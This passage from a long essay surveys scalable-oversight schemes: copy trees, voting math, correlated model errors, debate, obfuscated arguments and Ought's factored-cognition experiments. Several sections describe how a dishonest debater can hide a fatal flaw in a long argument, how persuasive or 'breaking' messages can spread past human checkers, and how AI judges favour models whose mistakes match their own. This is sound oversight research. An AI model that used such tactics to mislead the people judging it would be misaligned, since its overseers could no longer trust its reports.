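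Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a version of this in which a person and an AI system decide separately and a second person breaks any tie. If people are right with probability p and the machine with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, the procedure is right with probability

pq + p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)qp.

The terms cover the cases in which the first person and the machine are both right, only the first person is right and the second person agrees with her, and only the machine is right and the second person agrees with it. The second person is needed only when the first person and the machine disagree, so the expected number of people is 2 − [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]. With p and q both at 80 per cent, the procedure is right 89.6 per cent of the time, as often as a three-person vote. It uses 1.32 people on average, while the vote uses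 2.32 even if it stops whenever the first two agree.

Berger and colleagues then applied the procedure to six existing sets of human decisions with known answers. Two sets covered skin cancer diagnosis, two covered forecasts of world events, one covered spotting faked videos, and one covered predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. They went through the possible pairs of people with the machine's decision between them. The procedure beat a majority vote of three people on every set, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions. It also beat votes among fifteen people.

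But the machine alone did better than the procedure on all six sets. If mistakes were independent, people who are right 70 per cent of the time and a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time would together be right about 83 per cent of the time. In the data, people agreed with one another, and with the machine, more often than their accuracy alone would explain. When Berger and colleagues put the measured agreement into their model, it correctly predicted that the procedure would beat the human vote but not the machine. The gains over human voting are good evidence that a cross-check that takes little effort can help, but they come mostly from adding a judge that was more accurate than the people, and a tree made of copies of one person doesn't have one.

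### Which questions fit the formulas

All these calculations assume that others can recognise a copy's correct answer as correct, and that copies make mistakes independently. The parent-checking model works best if checking is also easier than answering, since otherwise the parent has to redo the subquestion herself.

| Question | Do right answers match? | Are mistakes independent? | Is checking easier? |
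|---|---|---|---|
| "Which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,633?" | Yes | Mostly | Much easier |
| "Does this contract mention a cancellation fee?" | Yes | Less so if the fee has an odd name | Only if the answer is yes |
| "What will repairs on this car cost per year?" | Roughly | Not if nobody has named the car | Only with repair records |
| "Should we go by the average when the chance is tiny?" | No | Probably not | No |

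Checking works best when an answer is easier to check than to find. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 24 divisions to find that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but anyone can check this with one multiplication. Many steps in calculations and proofs are similar, as are puzzles such as sudoku and facts that someone can look up. In such cases voting may work better than the formulas predict, because people who make mistakes tend to give different wrong numbers. If three copies vote and each wrong copy picks at random among 50 wrong numbers, two wrong copies rarely agree, and the tree can ask again when all three answers differ.

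If a copy says the contract includes a fee, she can give the page for the parent to read, but if she says there is no fee, the parent has to read the whole contract to be sure. The same goes for any claim that a search found nothing, including "No one has a good objection to this argument".

The repair question has a range of acceptable answers, so averaging suits it better than a strict vote, which would often produce no majority. If 25 copies give estimates that are typically £200 too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the average is typically only £40 out. One copy who is £500 too high raises the average by £20.

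Averaging can also help when people weigh many reasons, none of which settles the question alone. Suppose a family is deciding whether to move house and has 101 equally important reasons to weigh. If the tree judges each reason correctly 60 per cent of the time, and independently, a majority of its judgments are right about 98 per cent of the time. A mistake about any single reason matters only if the other hundred judgments are evenly split between right and wrong, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. By contrast, a proof of 101 steps, with each step right 99 per cent of the time, is free of mistakes only 36 per cent of the time.

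The way the tree combines its answers can matter more than how good each answer is. A tree can tolerate many mistakes if its conclusion rests on many separate reasons, but some questions don't allow this because a single answer can settle them. If the garage finds that the old car's brakes are about to fail, the car is unsafe to drive, however many favorable answers there are about running costs.

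## Errors that repetition does not remove

All copies of Hugh have the same education, habits and gaps in their knowledge, so they will often make the same mistakes. A vote among the copies does little to remove these shared errors. Copies may have the same blind spot, pass on the same persuasive falsehood, respond badly to the same strange message, or miss the same flaw in a long argument.

### Blind spots

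Suppose Hugh answers yes-or-no questions. He is wrong 1 per cent of the time on 98 per cent of them. The other 2 per cent involve something he misunderstands, and he gets those wrong 60 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens when his copies answer separately and vote.

| Copies voting | Wrong on easy questions | Wrong on difficult questions | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% | 2.2% |
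| 3 | 0.03% | 65% | 1.3% |
| 11 | almost never | 75% | 1.5% |
| 101 | almost never | 98% | 2.0% |
| Unlimited | never | always | 2.0% |

Three copies do better than one because they remove nearly all the mistakes on easy questions. After that, extra copies only make the majority more reliably wrong on the hard ones. Three copies are wrong about nine times as often as they would be if their mistakes were independent. Hugh is wrong 2.2 per cent of the time, so with independent mistakes three copies would be wrong 0.14 per cent of the time.

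In this example, close votes at least show which questions are likely to be difficult. With 25 copies, about 99 per cent of the difficult questions get five or more votes on each side, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 of the easy ones. The tree could set aside every question with a close vote for more work. But if Hugh were wrong 99 per cent of the time on the difficult questions, the votes on them would be as one-sided as the votes on the easy ones.

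People often treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) examined when this is justified by simulating people who chose among three answers. Each person's chance of being right was between one in three and certainty. Answers with more support were much more likely to be correct, whatever the group's size and mix of abilities. Agreement was also a sign that the people were competent, but a weaker one. The results were similar when the simulated people gave numerical estimates.

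The simulations assume that people answer independently and without bias, and that no one does worse than guessing. But Hugh does worse than guessing on his difficult questions. Numerical estimates can also be biased. In the earlier example of the old car, nobody named the model, so the copies' estimates of yearly repair costs centre on £600 instead of £1,000. Averaging more of them only brings the result closer to £600.

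Pfänder and colleagues also ran six experiments with 1,197 people in the UK. Participants judged people who agreed with each other to be more accurate and more competent, even without knowing anything else about them. The effect was weaker when those people had a systematic bias. A node could also give agreement less weight if she knew about the bias, but she is a copy of the people whose answers she is reading, so she may share the bias and not notice it.

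### Would different models help?

The tree could use different people or different AI models instead of copies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer choices, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

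Models from the same company gave matching wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. The comparison with random choice probably makes the overlap look worse than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two very different readers may choose the same one.

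Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a score that allows for how often accurate models agree anyway. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If they actually match on 91 per cent, they have gone half the way from 82 to 100, so their score is 0.5. In general,

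score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Their own version also uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

Shared errors weaken checking as well as voting. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51 per cent right while the smaller Qwen model got 41 per cent. The judges generally favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted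 for accuracy. A parent in the tree will similarly tend to approve wrong answers that she would have given herself.

Both studies measured overlap mainly on multiple-choice questions, with models released before mid-2025, so the figures may not carry over to newer models or open questions. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) expects AI systems doing safety research to have more correlated errors than people, because they share weights and training data. It also warns that training against human reviewers leaves the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to catch, and that existing ways of splitting up tasks have no good method for combining correlated evidence. If ten copies report the same conclusion, their parent can't easily tell how many independent reasons she has to believe it.

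A group of different people might have fewer blind spots in common than copies of one person. Kim and colleagues cite research in which language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. But different people also want different things, and Dai thought a tree might avoid a company's troubles mainly because copies share the same values.

### Arguments that survive some wrong answers

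Another remedy is to accept that the person has blind spots and look for conclusions that don't depend on them. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) applies this idea to debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Like the tree, debate often splits a claim into smaller claims, but the debaters follow only one branch down to a point the person can judge.

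Irving assumes that the person is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may change the person's answers to any fraction ε of the questions. If both debaters can think without limit, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of mistakes of that size. Suppose 60 of 101 equally important reasons favour moving house. Reversing two of them would not change the decision, but reversing one step of a 101-step proof would make the proof fail.

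Irving pointed out that it matters what ε is a fraction of. A person who is right about 98 per cent of everyday questions may be wrong about most of the odd ones that trained debaters end up asking. Dai raised the separate concern that the rule may reject too much. Even if Bob can replace the answers to only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, those may include every answer that bears on the claim. Dai's example was whether a particular computer program ever stops, since questions about that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs.

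Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes get more accurate answers to compare with the person's. Otherwise, he would raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". A larger team of philosophers might still disagree about whether the foundation should save 1,000 lives for certain or take a tiny chance of saving many more, leaving no agreed answer to compare with the person's.

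### Messages that spread because they persuade

Wentworth worries that because people choose which messages to repeat, the messages that reach the top of the tree will be those best at getting people to repeat them, whether or not they are true. For example, someone near the bottom might ignore her question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and then give an argument. If her parent in the tree finds it convincing, he passes it on, and his parent may do the same. People's habit of hiding evidence against their own answers helps such messages spread.

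When parents filter messages, the only falsehoods that reach people near the top of a tree can be the most convincing ones. Suppose a million false messages start at the bottom. Each parent has a 5 per cent chance of accepting and repeating most of them, but one message in a thousand is persuasive enough to have a 50 per cent chance. After three parents, about 125 messages of each kind are left. After six, about 16 of the persuasive ones are left and almost certainly none of the others.

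One reply is that the people in the tree can expect this. Hugh knows before he starts that a message from far below has survived many readers, so he can discount how convincing it seems. He can refuse any reply that doesn't answer his question. He can also ask new copies about the same subject without showing them the message, and see whether any reach the same conclusion. If such habits cut both rates of repetition to a tenth, the persuasive messages will almost certainly all be gone by the sixth parent too.

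The same habits also block messages that people need. A copy who is asked for the resale price of an old car and notices that its brakes are about to fail should say so. If each parent accepts such a warning nine times out of ten, a warning from nine levels below the top has only a 39 per cent chance of getting there. A rule against irrelevant replies also won't stop a falsehood given as an ordinary answer to the question.

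A commenter on Wentworth's post thought the tree was so vulnerable to this because its members rarely test anything. They suggested letting members run experiments on many of the subquestions, and asked whether Wentworth would expect any sufficiently large civilisation to be crippled in the same way. Human societies are full of catchy falsehoods, but science has still advanced, partly because experiments can refute popular ideas. A tree working on the ethics of tiny probabilities can't rely on this check, because it has no experiment to run.

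### Messages that reliably break a person

Some errors come from the question itself. If a message makes Hugh behave foolishly or stop cooperating, it will probably do the same to every copy of him who reads it. Christiano's security amplification is meant to make such messages harder to find. He cares more about how hard they are to find than about how common they are, because swindlers write convincing letters every day even though such letters are extremely rare among random strings of letters.

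Christiano's plan in *universality and security amplification* depends on how complex a message must be to do harm. Suppose we could measure complexity. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack, meaning the simplest series of messages that makes one person stop cooperating. Let k⁰ be the complexity of the simplest questions, which the tree doesn't split further. If k⁰ is below kᴬ, a large group can split any question into pieces too simple to contain an attack, and nobody has to read anything more complex than those pieces.

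When a ten-page letter asks the tree to approve a payment, no copy reads the whole letter. One copy receives a pointer to it and decides only what should happen next, perhaps that someone should find the sentence that asks for money. Another copy sees that sentence, and a third checks whether the bank details match the ones on file. If the letter relies on building up sympathy over ten pages, no copy reads enough of it to be persuaded that way.

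Christiano hopes that if security amplification alternates with distillation, each round will multiply the difficulty of finding a bad message. An attacker who needs a billion attempts and can make a million per second succeeds in about 17 minutes. Two rounds that each make the search a thousand times harder would raise that to about 32 years. But the method removes only weaknesses that came from the original person, and training may add others.

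A group can be unsafe even if its members exchange only small messages. One commenter compared splitting up tasks to programming, where it is easy to make a mistake in the instructions. Another thought that a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents wouldn't necessarily behave well. The 2,750 copies each saw a short, simple question and accepted one swap between a safer and a riskier way of saving lives, but together they supported a conclusion that most of them would have rejected. Researchers don't seem to have pursued the idea much further. Someone who later searched the forum LessWrong for discussion of it found one passing reference in three years.

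Restricting what people read also removes some of the skill they would bring to philosophy. In an old joke, nothing is better than a long and happy life, and a sandwich is better than nothing, so a sandwich is better than a long and happy life. A copy who sees only the first statement will probably accept it, and another who sees only the second will accept that one. A third, who sees only letters, will agree that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who reads all three lines notices at once that "nothing" changes meaning.

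The tree can add a step in which someone checks whether each word keeps its meaning, but first someone has to know that the step is needed. Much of an experienced philosopher's ability to spot suspicious arguments may come from reading them whole. If k⁰ has to be very low to keep people safe, the tree would need explicit rules for skills that nobody has yet managed to write down.

### Flaws that no one can locate

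People may also be able to tell that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. In its tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

The number 8,633, which is 89 × 97, can serve as a small example. There is a quick way to show that it isn't prime without finding either factor. If a number p above 2 is prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so the number must have factors. Now suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and supports this with four smaller claims:

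- It has no factor from 2 to 24.
- It has no factor from 25 to 47.
- It has no factor from 48 to 70.
- It has no factor from 71 to 92.

If all four were true, 8,633 would be prime, since any composite number of that size has a prime factor no larger than 92. The last claim is false, and anyone can find that out for such a small number. Barnes and Christiano used a number with 617 digits that is extremely hard to factor. The quick test still shows that one of the claims is false, but neither debater can tell which one. If they pick one of the four ranges at random, the claim about it will be true three times out of four. If they keep splitting their range into four and picking again, the chance that it still contains the factor falls to about one in a million after ten picks.

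An honest debater can give a long, correct argument and still fail to convince the judge if her opponent says that it contains a mistake he can't find. The judge can check some of the steps and find them all right, but he would probably find the same in a dishonest argument with very few wrong steps. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking 50 at random finds it only 5 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or if its conclusion would hold despite a few mistakes.

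They didn't think the factoring example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that her own proof is easy to check. They were more worried about ordinary questions. They could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had studied, including ones about an iceberg and a ball on a string. In their method, a debater starts with the answer she has to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim supports her answer, then repeats the process. If her answer is wrong, she soon has many false claims to build on, and each sounds like something an honest person might say.

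The problem affects Amplification as well as debate, and it can arise even when everyone is honest. Hugh may split a question in a way that hides a mistake from everyone, including himself. An ideal tree with enough people could check every step, so for moderately long arguments the problem mainly affects practical versions that explore only some of the branches. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach an answer through a fairly short computation whose human-readable version is far too long to write out. Similarly, Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of something they couldn't prove step by step to a layperson.

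### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to deal with such arguments. In this version of debate, Alice splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob says how likely each one is to be true without having to find the mistake. Alice then picks a claim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains points if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she was wrong.

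Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime. She divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows from a quick primality test that one range contains a factor, but not which one, so he gives each of her four claims a 75 per cent chance of being true. If Alice bets that one of these figures is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can also say that exactly one of the claims is false, so he doesn't have to accept her conclusion.

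The theorem covers yes-or-no questions for which a correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that people could check step by step, even if it is much too long for them to read. It has two parts:

- If Alice can correctly answer every smaller question that comes up, and her way of splitting the claim is stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average by telling the truth, whatever Bob does. Here d is the number of levels of splitting.
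- Whatever Alice does, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average earnings to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here P is how often her original answer is right, and η is a small allowance that Bob can reduce by doing more computation.

An Alice who is right only half the time can therefore earn little more than half of what an honest Alice can. Training that rewards her for these earnings should push her towards the truth.

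The number ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to changes in the smaller answers. If each smaller answer has at most a probability ε of being changed, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most of them do. To reverse the answer, someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. In a proof where all ten steps must hold, ρ is 10. The number of debates needed to give a useful training signal grows like ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With ten levels, this means about a million debates if ρ is 4 and ten billion if ρ is 10.

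The method rejects true arguments that Alice can't make stable, though Bob doesn't need stability to defend himself against false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical proofs with a computer program and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The bound on Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of claims, q, that he has to judge at once. It includes a factor of 2³𐞥, which is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten.

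An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its six authors later found and fixed the mistake. The corrected version, dated July 2026, guarantees that Alice does best on average by answering correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge gets every debate right. It also treats the person's answers in the last round as correct, so any systematic error in those answers remains.

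Philosophical questions may meet neither of the conditions Alice needs. Nobody knows whether anyone could answer all the smaller questions correctly. The chain of 2,750 swaps is also about as unstable as an argument can be, because rejecting any one swap breaks it. Whether or not the conclusion is true, Bob could defeat the chain by assigning each swap a small chance of being wrong.

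## Experiments with people who see only a piece of the problem

The calculations above used invented error rates. In 2018 and 2019, Ought ran experiments to see how real people do when each works on a small piece of a hard problem without knowing the big picture. Ought (2018) gave this question as the purpose of its factored cognition project. The two best-documented experiments are a relay of programmers and a study in which people judged arguments one step at a time.

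### Ten minutes each

Ben Goldhaber ran the relay for Ought from September to November 2018. It used puzzles from the website Project Euler, which need both mathematical insight and a working program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and start on the code. A second player, who hadn't seen any of this, then took over the notes and code for ten minutes, and so on until someone's program gave the right answer, which the website could confirm. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

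The 103 volunteers worked for about 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 problems they started. Most problems got little work. Ought (2018) gave a slightly earlier count of 281 turns, which is about seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem, and fifteen of the problems never got past five players. Ought had expected a relay to be much slower than one person, so many of these relays stopped too early to show whether a longer one would have worked.

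Some relays went well. Players solved a problem called Prize Strings in three turns, each building quickly on the last. The longest relay failed after 41 players and almost seven hours of work. Its task was to count certain numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9. The program tracked which digits each number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused, and the mistake was still there after the last turn. Goldhaber thought the problem was too large and complex for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes. Adding players doesn't help much with a mistake like that, because each has the same ten minutes and must first catch up.

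### Notes too long to read

One player compared the relay to going back to a project of their own after a long break. A few times they opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and reading it took the whole ten minutes. They made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task. In a problem about prime numbers, for example, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which they could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Finding a bug was harder, because it often meant understanding both the problem and the code.

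Another participant gave Wentworth a gloomier account, which he used to argue against splitting up problems. The participant said people kept repeating one another's work until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. Wentworth remembered the turns as five minutes long, though he wasn't sure, and they were actually ten.

Shah had predicted something similar before anyone played. He thought the fifth player might solve a 45-minute problem alone, whatever the first four had written. For a problem that would take him about five hours, he expected a relay to need more than 1,500 players. He later said he would have been much more optimistic if each player had had half an hour. If the fifth player did sometimes work alone, some of the solved problems may not be evidence that dividing up work helps, because one person did the thinking.

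According to Ought, players needed several attempts to learn to leave the problem in a better state for the next player instead of getting as far as they could themselves. They began to label their notes so that others would know what to skip, and in at least one document they suggested that someone spend a whole turn tidying up. But longer explanations aren't always better. In a similar experiment by other researchers, people passed on limited information about how to use a tool, and including a theory of why it worked could make the next person do worse. The researchers suspected that the theory made people stop experimenting too soon.

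Goldhaber didn't think the relay gave much evidence about whether people can split up hard thinking. He couldn't tell whether the groups failed because of the problems, the mix of players or the software. Some of the players couldn't have solved the problems alone either, and Ought didn't run a proper comparison with people working by themselves. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on this kind of puzzle.

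A relay also differs from HCH in being a chain rather than a tree. Each relay player can see the whole problem, and everything she needs has to go through one growing document. In a tree, each person gets her own question and never has to read ten pages of other people's attempts, but the person who wrote the question may have left out something important, such as the model of the car.

### Trees that took too long

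Ought also ran small experiments with trees, using an app called Mosaic. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from organisations such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most sessions used reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. A participant saw one question at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or pass subquestions on to others.

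An SAT question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but doubted that the sessions had reached the hardest part. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and that limiting how much they could read and write would work better.

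In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the job of judging other people's answers. As Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains, judging is often easier, as with a finished sudoku, and splitting up any interesting task had turned out to need an enormous tree. The new experiments worked like this:

1. A judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but could read only 650 characters, far less than the review.
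2. Two experts who had read the review gave different answers. One was honest, and the other was trying to trick the judge.
3. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and a new judge with the same limits decided which answer to believe.
4. That judge could ask questions too, and so on, until someone decided without asking anything.

The experts could argue as they liked, but they couldn't lie about what the review said or where it said it.

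These trees also grew too large. In the most extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions, and after more than two months they still had not answered the top-level question. Ought then had the two experts agree to explore just one path down the tree and concede the rest. This made the trees small enough to finish, but also much more like a debate.

Ought had hoped that good ways of splitting questions would emerge as people played. Some interesting tactics did, but many depended on the rules of the game or on the music reviews. Christiano and Saunders contributed a more general strategy, in which the judge always starts by asking what procedure to use to compare the two answers, and then follows it. Christiano thinks a question close to this one separates adults from the four-year-old asked about political economy. The strategy helps only if someone can supply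 a good procedure. Ought saw promise in it but didn't think that it, or any of the other strategies, was enough on its own.

Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full-time, preferably people who knew some probability and logic. That is closer to Saunders's picture of a research team writing a manual than to a crowd working out its own methods. By October 2019, Ought hadn't shown that the approach worked reliably even for reading comprehension.

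### Judging an argument one step at a time

In January 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, a simpler experiment with shorter arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that she thought was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. She then built a case for the claim, true or not, and another expert added quotations from the review that counted against it. Each claim came in three versions:

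- At depth 0, judges saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations.

The judges hadn't read the review. At depth 2, each one saw a single step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims, assumed the subclaims were all true, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

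The analysis covered 49 of these claim trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. At depth 2 the trees had 207 steps in total, and judges made 1,552 estimates. Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. The judges therefore couldn't guess the answers from general knowledge about films.

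To turn the estimates into a verdict, Ought had to choose whose estimate to use for each step and how high it had to be. The settings that worked best at depth 2 took roughly the lowest estimate anyone gave and required it to be above 23 per cent, so in effect one very sceptical judge could get a claim rejected. With these settings, Ought accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) was 0.91, recall (the share of true claims accepted) was 0.42, and accuracy (the share of all verdicts that were right) was 0.69.

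Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and the results change a lot under others:

| Estimate used for each step | Must be above | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly the lowest | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Roughly the lowest | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so the accuracy in the last row is barely an improvement. The best precision, 0.91, rests on only 11 accepted claims, and one more mistake would have lowered it to about 0.82. Ought called the method brittle. The experiment is some evidence that people who see one step each can tell good arguments from bad ones, but 0.91 probably overstates how well they do it.

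At its own best settings, depth 1 did almost as well as depth 2, with a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.36 and an accuracy of 0.65. Ought couldn't say whether the difference was real, and depth 2 had a slight advantage because some of its judges saw more text. Shah's argument from size depends on each increase helping at least a little, and this small test didn't settle whether adding a level helped.

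The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and on average they leaned towards believing what they read, even when it was false. Copies of one trusting person would share that tendency. Saunders and his colleagues listed other weaknesses. The expert who built each case was an Ought employee who had also chosen the claim and was told to pick one that suited a depth-2 argument. Some judges saw several steps of the same argument, though Ought asked them to say so and left out the estimates they thought this had affected.

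### How a true quotation misleads

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert backed it with two quotations from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotations has good reason to think the claim is probably true. But the characters were adults, one of them a college graduate, and the reviewer was calling them immature.

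Ought described the general pattern with probabilities. Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the full review. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

As in the example of the family's car, the judge who says 60 per cent is making a sensible estimate given what she has seen.

The other expert was meant to supply the missing context, but she could only quote the review, and judges saw no more than about 200 characters of quotations. The evidence that the activists were adults was scattered through a review that might be 5,000 characters long. Ought suggested letting her make claims, such as "These activists are adults", and support them with more quotations for another judge to check. That would probably help here, because she had read the whole review and knew what was missing, but it wouldn't help in a tree where nobody has seen the whole text.

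Judges also failed to notice missing evidence. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement was spreading around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. Both sound like support, but neither says that the politics pleased the reviewer, and no quotation could show judges that this link was missing. The reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history.

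Ought studied such failures using the settings in the third row of the table. The figures in that row work out to eight accepted false claims, but Ought counted nine in its discussion and attributed eight of them at least partly to judges who didn't notice missing evidence.

With the same settings it also rejected 12 true claims. In six of these cases, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small argument. For example, one reviewer spends a paragraph on the petty cruelties that a woman called Ruth puts up with until she snaps. The reviewer's admiration for the film is clear from the whole paragraph but not from any single sentence, so a reader who sees one sentence at a time would miss it. Ought expected larger trees to help because they would leave room to discuss such evidence. Eight of the 12 rejections had a simpler cause, mistakes the experts made in building the argument.

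### Why deep trees remained untested

Christiano and his critics disagree about trees with many levels, in which nobody sees the whole problem and the people have to work out for themselves how to split it. The relay had no tree. In the argument experiment, someone who had read the entire review did all the splitting, and the judges only checked the result. The experiment therefore tested whether people can verify a finished argument in pieces, but not whether they could have found it that way, which was the point of Yudkowsky's objection. The arguments also had only a few steps, and their claims stayed close to what the reviews said.

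Ought hoped eventually to judge whole collections of books and to use trees of depth 5. If every claim above the bottom level of such a tree rests on three others, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 claims. If each claim needs seven or eight judges, as in the experiment, judging the top claim takes about 900 estimates.

Accuracy would also be a problem in deeper trees. The depth-2 arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and Ought accepted 42 per cent of the true ones. If steps pass or fail independently, each good step passed about 81 per cent of the time. At that rate, a true claim with three levels and 13 steps would be accepted only about 7 per cent of the time, and one with 121 steps almost never. Judges might do better on simpler steps, and a less strict rule would accept more true claims. But we can't infer how well or badly a deep tree would perform from the results of a shallow one.

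A commenter on Ought's strategy thought Ought had chosen tasks where success would help show that such systems are safe, rather than tasks where failure would show that factored cognition doesn't work. Shah also remembered Ought looking for the hardest cases. If so, poor results are weaker evidence against the tree than they seem. Still, the long tree about the album review dealt with a fairly ordinary question, and 22 people couldn't finish it in two months.

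### What became of the programme

Ought (2020) reports that it finished its experiments on splitting up evaluation at the end of 2019. Evans (2020) summarised the results for other alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later asked in a comment whether this was the last update. He didn't find the experiments very conclusive, and he wanted to know what had happened to the follow-ups and what that implied for schemes that depend on splitting up thought.

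By October 2020 Ought was building Elicit, then a tool that helped people make forecasts. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) said that human work was too expensive for the scale it wanted. It still listed factored cognition and debate among the "yet unproven" approaches that machine learning would probably need to do better than people at such forecasts. Ought therefore gave cost as its reason for turning to machines, not a finding that people can't divide their thinking. Ought's *Updates*, a list of its posts, includes no human experiment after the one on film reviews. Elicit became an assistant that finds and summarises research papers, and Ought went on to split reasoning tasks among language models instead of people.

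In 2022, Ought's staff were asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition. They weren't sure of any work besides their own on Elicit, but they named interested researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind. By then, studies of debate with one or two rounds of argument had given negative results. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, wondered how much this was because supervisors saw only a little context, and how much it was because of particular choices about how people interacted with the models. Goldhaber had been unable to separate similar causes in the relay.

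Ought (2023) announced in September that it had spun off Elicit as a separate company, which had raised $9 million and taken on most of the staff. The board that decided on the sale consisted of Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt. It expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, but said Ought might resume its activities if Elicit made enough money.

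## Experiments with language models that divide a task among copies

Ought stopped using human workers because of their cost, and language models remove most of that cost. A researcher can start a thousand copies of a model, give each a small piece of a task, and try a different way of splitting it the next day. Like the people in the tree, and unlike employees, the copies start out identical and remember nothing of earlier questions.

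### Puzzles and novels

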